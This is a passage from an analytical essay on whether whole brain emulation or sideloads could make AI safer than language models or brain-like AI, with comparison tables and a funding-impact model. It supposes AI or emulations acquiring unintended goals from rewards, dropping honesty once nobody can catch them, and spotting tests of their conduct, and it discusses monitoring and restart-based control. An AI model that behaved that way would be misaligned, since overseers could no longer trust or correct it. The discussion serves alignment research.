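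Neural sideloads need no scanning factory, but they need recordings that nobody can make yet. Schons estimates that researchers have individually recorded about 0% of human neurons, and he thinks recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Developers would therefore have to rely on coarse scans and a very good generic model. If that model could do an engineer's job after a few hours of adjustment to one engineer, it would already contain most of what an engineer needs to know, so its developers would have built brain-like AGI before the first useful sideload. A neural sideload could clearly arrive before AGI only if most of its skill came from the individual's recordings, which would require far more data from each person.

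Once AGI existed, neural sideloads might arrive sooner than uploads, because the donor could stay alive and nobody would have to build thousands of microscopes. The wait would depend on how much data about the person the sideload required. Under the earlier assumptions about data rates, collecting it could take from a few days in a scanner to several years of daily sessions.

Text sideloads have arrived before AGI, at least by the stricter definitions of AGI. They are still a poor route to early AI because their skills come from the language model they run on.

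## How emulation compares with other routes to transformative AI

Supporters of emulation mainly argue that a copy of a decent person would have decent motives, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a machine built from scratch. They rarely claim that emulation would be faster or cheaper than the route AI companies already have, which earns money and improves every few months.

### Four alternatives

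Most developers are scaling up language models. They train a large network to predict text, then shape its behaviour with feedback and rewards. The resulting systems are still unreliable on long, open-ended work, and the best agents fall short of professionals on most freelance projects. Improvements cost a great deal to develop but little to distribute, because every user can switch to the new version at once. These systems get their goals from training, so badly chosen rewards can give them goals their makers never intended.

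Developers of brain-like AI would first have to discover how the brain learns, then write a reward function, the part of the software that determines what the system learns to seek. Steven Byrnes, who has studied this route for years, wants to base it on two human drives. The first would reward the system when people feel good, and the second when they think well of it. He fears an AI with only the first drive might drug everyone into permanent bliss. The second should counteract this by making the system take pride in honesty and in respecting people's wishes, but he does not know how to balance the two. He thinks building brain-like AGI would probably end in human extinction, and is looking for a plan that might prevent it.

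An upload would keep drives such as bloodlust and the pursuit of status, which Byrnes would leave out of an AI. It would also keep every good impulse that nobody yet understands well enough to program.

A third route, confusingly called *Cognitive Emulation*, would copy the logic of human thought without regard to neurons. The AI safety company Conjecture published the proposal in early 2023. Conjecture wants a chess program, for instance, to play well for the reasons a strong human player does. Its engineers would build such systems from parts they understand and keep track of any part that works for unknown reasons. They would try to leave out emotions and desires, so that a system's goals came from its user. As a test, an organisation should be able to replace its human staff with these systems and behave much as before.

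Conjecture concedes that its approach would reach AGI more slowly. It compares the approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took far more hand-crafting than the later AlphaZero and played worse. The company withheld most technical details because it feared helping competitors. Readers asked why anyone would adopt a slower method, and one thought the project should have started seven years earlier.

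The last alternative is to enhance living people. The forum post *We have to Upgrade* argues that humans will lose control of AI unless they become superintelligent themselves, perhaps through brain–computer interfaces. In 2023 its author expected a useful upgrade in about 15 years but a loss of control in about six. One commenter replied that interfaces would let people keep up with AI for a few months at most, because people think slowly however fast they can communicate. Genetic engineering would take decades to help, because genes affect intelligence largely through early brain development. Interfaces might still help in other ways, such as by letting rival leaders check each other's honesty about an AI treaty.

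| Route | What is still missing | How cheaply developers could improve it | Where its goals come from | How well people could inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | A human scan, models of each cell type, plasticity rules | Expensively: a new person needs a new scan, and brains are hard to redesign | The person | Every simulated neuron is visible, but few are understood |
| Neural sideload | Detailed recordings and a good generic model | With more recording sessions or a better generic model | Partly the person, partly the generic model | About as well as other large networks |
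| Text sideload | Any skill the language model lacks | Very cheaply: edit the files or change the model | The model's training, with the person's opinions added | The files are readable, the model only partly |
| Scaled language models | Reliability on long, open-ended work | Cheaply per user, after costly training | Text, feedback and rewards | Every number is visible, but understanding is partial |
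| Brain-like AI | The brain's learning methods | Probably cheaply, once it works | A reward function that programmers write | The reward function is readable, but what the system learns may not be |
| Conjecture's approach | A demonstrated method | Slowly, with much human design | The user's instructions | Very well, if the method works |
| Enhanced humans | A large, safe improvement | Expensively, one person at a time | The person | Poorly, though other people know them |

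*Biological superintelligence*, another forum post, argues that uploads, implants, coarse brain simulations and bioengineered brains would all avoid the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI's goals match what people want. That is hard to accept for coarse simulations, because they copy the brain's general design rather than a particular person, and someone would still have to supply their motives.

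### The case for copying a trusted person

Many people who worried about AI once thought emulation would be safer. The AI safety researcher Anna Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that, in an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. She argues that psychologists already know a lot about people, so developers could choose suitable volunteers and design institutions that reward them for behaving well. Fast copies of these people could then monitor later, less human AI.

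Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* describes more advantages, which she worked out with Carl Shulman. Besides testing and restarting an emulation, developers could give it a carefully limited role. Faster chips normally give AI an advantage over the humans who study it, but emulated researchers would speed up too.

Salamon thinks that unless something stopped AGI research, a world with emulations would soon have AGI too, because emulated researchers could design it faster than biological ones. Emulation would help only if the people who built AGI were more careful as a result.

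The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists four things an emulation might offer that other AI does not: a particular person's identity and expertise, human values, predictable mental limits, and public trust. It gives little weight to the last two, because engineers could build limits into an AI deliberately and biological people with good tools could provide oversight that the public would trust. The first two are useful only if the copy is accurate and stays trustworthy.

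### Small errors in brain chemistry

Modest chemical changes can alter a person. The memo's examples are antidepressants, which change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, which make it harder to form memories. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. Yet patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo concludes that moment-to-moment brain activity is fairly robust, while learning and temperament are easily disturbed. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might therefore hold a normal conversation but gradually become a different person.

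Defenders can answer that most of these changes do not make people dangerous. Millions of people take antidepressants and remain good colleagues, and both common versions of the enzyme occur in trustworthy people. A small error in an emulation might likewise produce a slightly different but still decent person. But this argument applies only to changes within the normal human range. A wrong plasticity rule could affect trillions of synapses in a way that no drug or gene does and, according to the memo, might push the emulation into states that no living brain can enter.

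Salamon's idea of testing and restarting would catch some errors, but it would be expensive. Suppose developers ran 1,000 independent one-hour trials at the $8,000 an hour calculated earlier, and the emulation behaved well in all of them. After spending $8 million, they could be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about three such hours in 1,000. One copy running at five times normal speed would work another 1,000 hours in just over eight days.

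Making the emulation more intelligent would be a far bigger intervention than giving someone a drug. Salamon herself warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. The argument from inherited motives therefore applies best to an unmodified copy, which is also the least capable kind.

### Power and isolation

Even a perfect copy would live in circumstances that no human has experienced. It might control thousands of other copies, and it would have few people to talk to at its own speed. To a copy running at five times normal speed, a colleague who took an hour to reply would seem to take five hours. Copies would probably spend most of their time with other copies, who would share their blind spots.

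Byrnes has worried about a similar problem in brain-like AI. He notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. If people are honest mainly because someone might catch them, their honesty could disappear once they are powerful enough to be sure nobody will. People sometimes behave badly when they have unchecked power or no social contact.

Byrnes counters that people also take pride in being honest. They may defend an unpopular principle when they expect only scorn, or care what a fictional character would think of them. He gives the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive extreme power, but not automatically.

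For emulations, this makes the choice of volunteer important but insufficient. For nearly all candidates, the record shows only how they behaved when others could punish them. Developers could test a copy by giving it apparent power in a convincing virtual world, though a clever copy might suspect the test. They could also restart the copy every week from the same saved state, before its values had time to change. It would lose everything it had learned that week, so this would work only for short, separate tasks.

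Cole Wyeth proposes uploading several people who could restrain one another. That would be a better safeguard, but a company with one good scan could start making copies immediately.

### Whether people could see inside

Conjecture calls emulations "big black boxes of weird computation". In its view, people who consider them safe trust the process that made them. They reason that if scanning copies a person faithfully, the result should act like that person, even if nobody can explain why. Conjecture instead wants to build systems that engineers can understand directly.

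The memo goes further and says that people have much greater visibility into language models than they would have into emulations, and that developers will probably have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI than emulations. It offers no measurements to support the comparison. The claim about visibility also needs qualifying, because developers could read, alter and replay everything in an emulation, just as they can in a language model.

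Researchers would find it harder to interpret what they observed inside an emulation than inside a language model. A language model consists of a few kinds of component that engineers chose and repeated many times, whereas a brain contains many types of cell and, because it evolved, has no design documentation. An emulation would also have far more parts, and each experiment would need thousands of chips. People have long experience of judging human character, but that experience might mislead them if the emulation had faults no human has.

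Some supporters want to study an emulation as a working example of human values, even if it never does any work. According to the memo, this probably wouldn't help much. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text, and researchers can interview people without subjecting them to a fatal brain scan. Because people's values differ, a single emulation might also be a poor guide, and each additional one would require another such scan.

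### Competitors who do not wait

A careful project could lose to a careless one, as Shulman warned about rival emulation companies. The memo makes the same point about AI in general. If ordinary AI were cheaper and easier to improve, every developer would have to hold back for emulation to catch up. According to the memo, this is unlikely without a global moratorium.

Salamon's reply depends on how fast emulations run. She says the United States had a four-year lead with the nuclear bomb. If a country had the same lead in emulation and could run its researchers at a thousand times normal speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. At five times normal speed, which seems possible on current hardware, they would have 20. That would still be valuable, but it assumes that competitors stay four years behind and have no fast AI researchers of their own.

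Shulman's plan to use untrustworthy emulations under supervision would reduce how far a cautious company falls behind rival emulation companies. It helps much less against a company that already has AGI, because that company's AI could do the same research more cheaply.

At a workshop on emulation, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell said that for emulation to be economic, its total cost must not exceed that of AGI. He also considered paying for a few expensive uploads to make AGI behave as people want, and then having the AGI do the work instead of employing uploads on a large scale. But the uploads would still have to exist before developers settled how AGI should behave.

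### What early funding would buy

The memo asks what an extra $100 million, spent before AGI, would achieve. It assumes that emulation arrives after AGI and matters only if governments have halted further AI development. The money is then useful only if emulations are ready just before the halt collapses, when they would otherwise have come just after. The chance of this is

V ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT)

where h is the chance per month that the halt collapses, T is the number of months needed to build an emulation, and Δ is the number of months that the funding saves. If h is very high, the halt ends long before emulations are ready. If h is very low, they arrive in time anyway. V is highest when h = 1/T, that is, when the halt lasts on average exactly as long as the work takes.

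The memo estimates Δ by considering how much all emulation research before AGI would shorten the work afterwards, and what share of that research the extra money would pay for.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before then | Time saved by the whole field | Share due to the extra $100 million | Time saved by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
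| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

With Δ at 0.3 months and T at 12, V is at most 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3%, since the halt is unlikely to last exactly the right length of time. It then multiplies V by three more guesses:

reduction in risk = V × U × M × R

U is the chance that emulations would be useful for safety (10%). M is the chance that governments would agree to a halt if emulations were useful (10%). R is how much emulations would then reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction (10 percentage points). The result is 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million.

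That is not negligible if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Three millionths of eight billion people is 24,000, so the cost would be about $4,200 per expected life saved. According to the memo, the investment is still probably not cost-effective, because it competes with other ways of reducing the same risk. By the memo's figures, $10 million would reduce the risk five times as much per dollar as $100 million, while $1 billion would reduce it a sixth as much per dollar.

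Because the formula multiplies its inputs, anyone who disagrees with several of them can reach a very different answer.

| Assumption changed | Reduction in risk from $100 million |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 percentage points |
| The halt lasts the ideal length of time | 0.0009 |
| Emulations are 50% likely to be useful | 0.0015 |
| The funding saves three months instead of nine days | 0.003 |
| Usefulness and a halt are each 50% likely | 0.0075 |

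The estimate also leaves out any chance that the money helps emulation arrive before AGI. Suppose the money raised that chance by a tenth of a percentage point. With the same values for U and R, and no need for a halt, the benefit would be 0.001 percentage points, about three times the memo's estimate. Nobody has shown that $100 million would have even this effect, but people who expect AGI to take decades have reason to include the possibility.

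Correcting a second omission weakens the case for funding. By the memo's estimate, the same $100 million might also bring AGI forward by 0.8 days. If an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would increase it by about 0.002 percentage points, seven times the estimated benefit of funding. Funding would do more harm than good if an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points.

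### The supporters' case

People who fund emulation usually start from a different scenario, in which it arrives in time to compete with AGI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford. The institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, hoped that software minds with human values might reduce the danger from AI that lacks those values. It said this would work only if AGI does not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and that effort does not create new risks or ethical problems.

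The first condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2023, since some leading developers now expect a form of AGI within a few years. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI safety, said at the workshop that she had already shortened her estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five. Short forecasts weaken Carboncopies' argument for emulation as insurance against a stall in AI less than they weaken a plan to develop emulation before AGI.

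On the second condition, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome argued that a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. But by the estimate given earlier, the microscopes alone would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, even if someone built a fast enough model. Supporters and critics differ most on the third condition. Foresight Institute reported no consensus and acknowledged that emulation research might help AI developers more than it helped safety. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would make matters worse.

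The workshop's participants voted to give three projects small grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The winners planned to survey brain-imaging methods. The runners-up wanted to emulate a very simple set of neurons and check that the copy had captured a memory. They estimated that a full version would cost between $550,000 and about $1 million, excluding a building.

This memory project seems a better investment than an early attempt at a human scan. Failure would show that even a simple memory depends on something the scan missed. The memo's figures also support spending small sums, so supporters and critics may disagree less about spending another million dollars than about spending another billion. But success would reveal something about how memories work, which AI developers could also use.

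### Costs to the people copied

Scanning a healthy volunteer would kill them. Scanning only people who were already dying would avoid this, but illness might have damaged their brains, and the best candidates for a job might not be among them. The first volunteers would take the greatest risk, since nobody could repeat a failed scan.

The copy might suffer as well. An early emulation could wake confused, unable to form memories and aware that something was wrong. Developers would want to restart it thousands of times to find the fault. Distillation might require them to run it through years of experience just to produce training data. At the workshop, the philosopher Robert Long presented emulations as an easy case for moral concern because they would be similar to humans. It is much less clear whether a language model can suffer.

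Repeated tests, memory resets and tight control make an emulation safer to use, but all of them would be abuses if done to a person. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes the dangers, for AI in general, of building unaligned systems that threaten humanity and of mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Salamon accepted that moral objections might prevent the strictest forms of control. Developers could ask the volunteer for consent before the scan, but the copy might change its mind.

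Sideloads avoid the destructive scan, but a neural sideload could still be an incomplete mind. In *Zendegi*, a campaign group called the Cis-Humanist League objects to conscious software that cannot control its own destiny. Nasim comes to agree after Martin's death. She still thinks uploading a whole person is a noble goal, but she objects to trying to "squeeze some abridged, mutilated person through the first available aperture".
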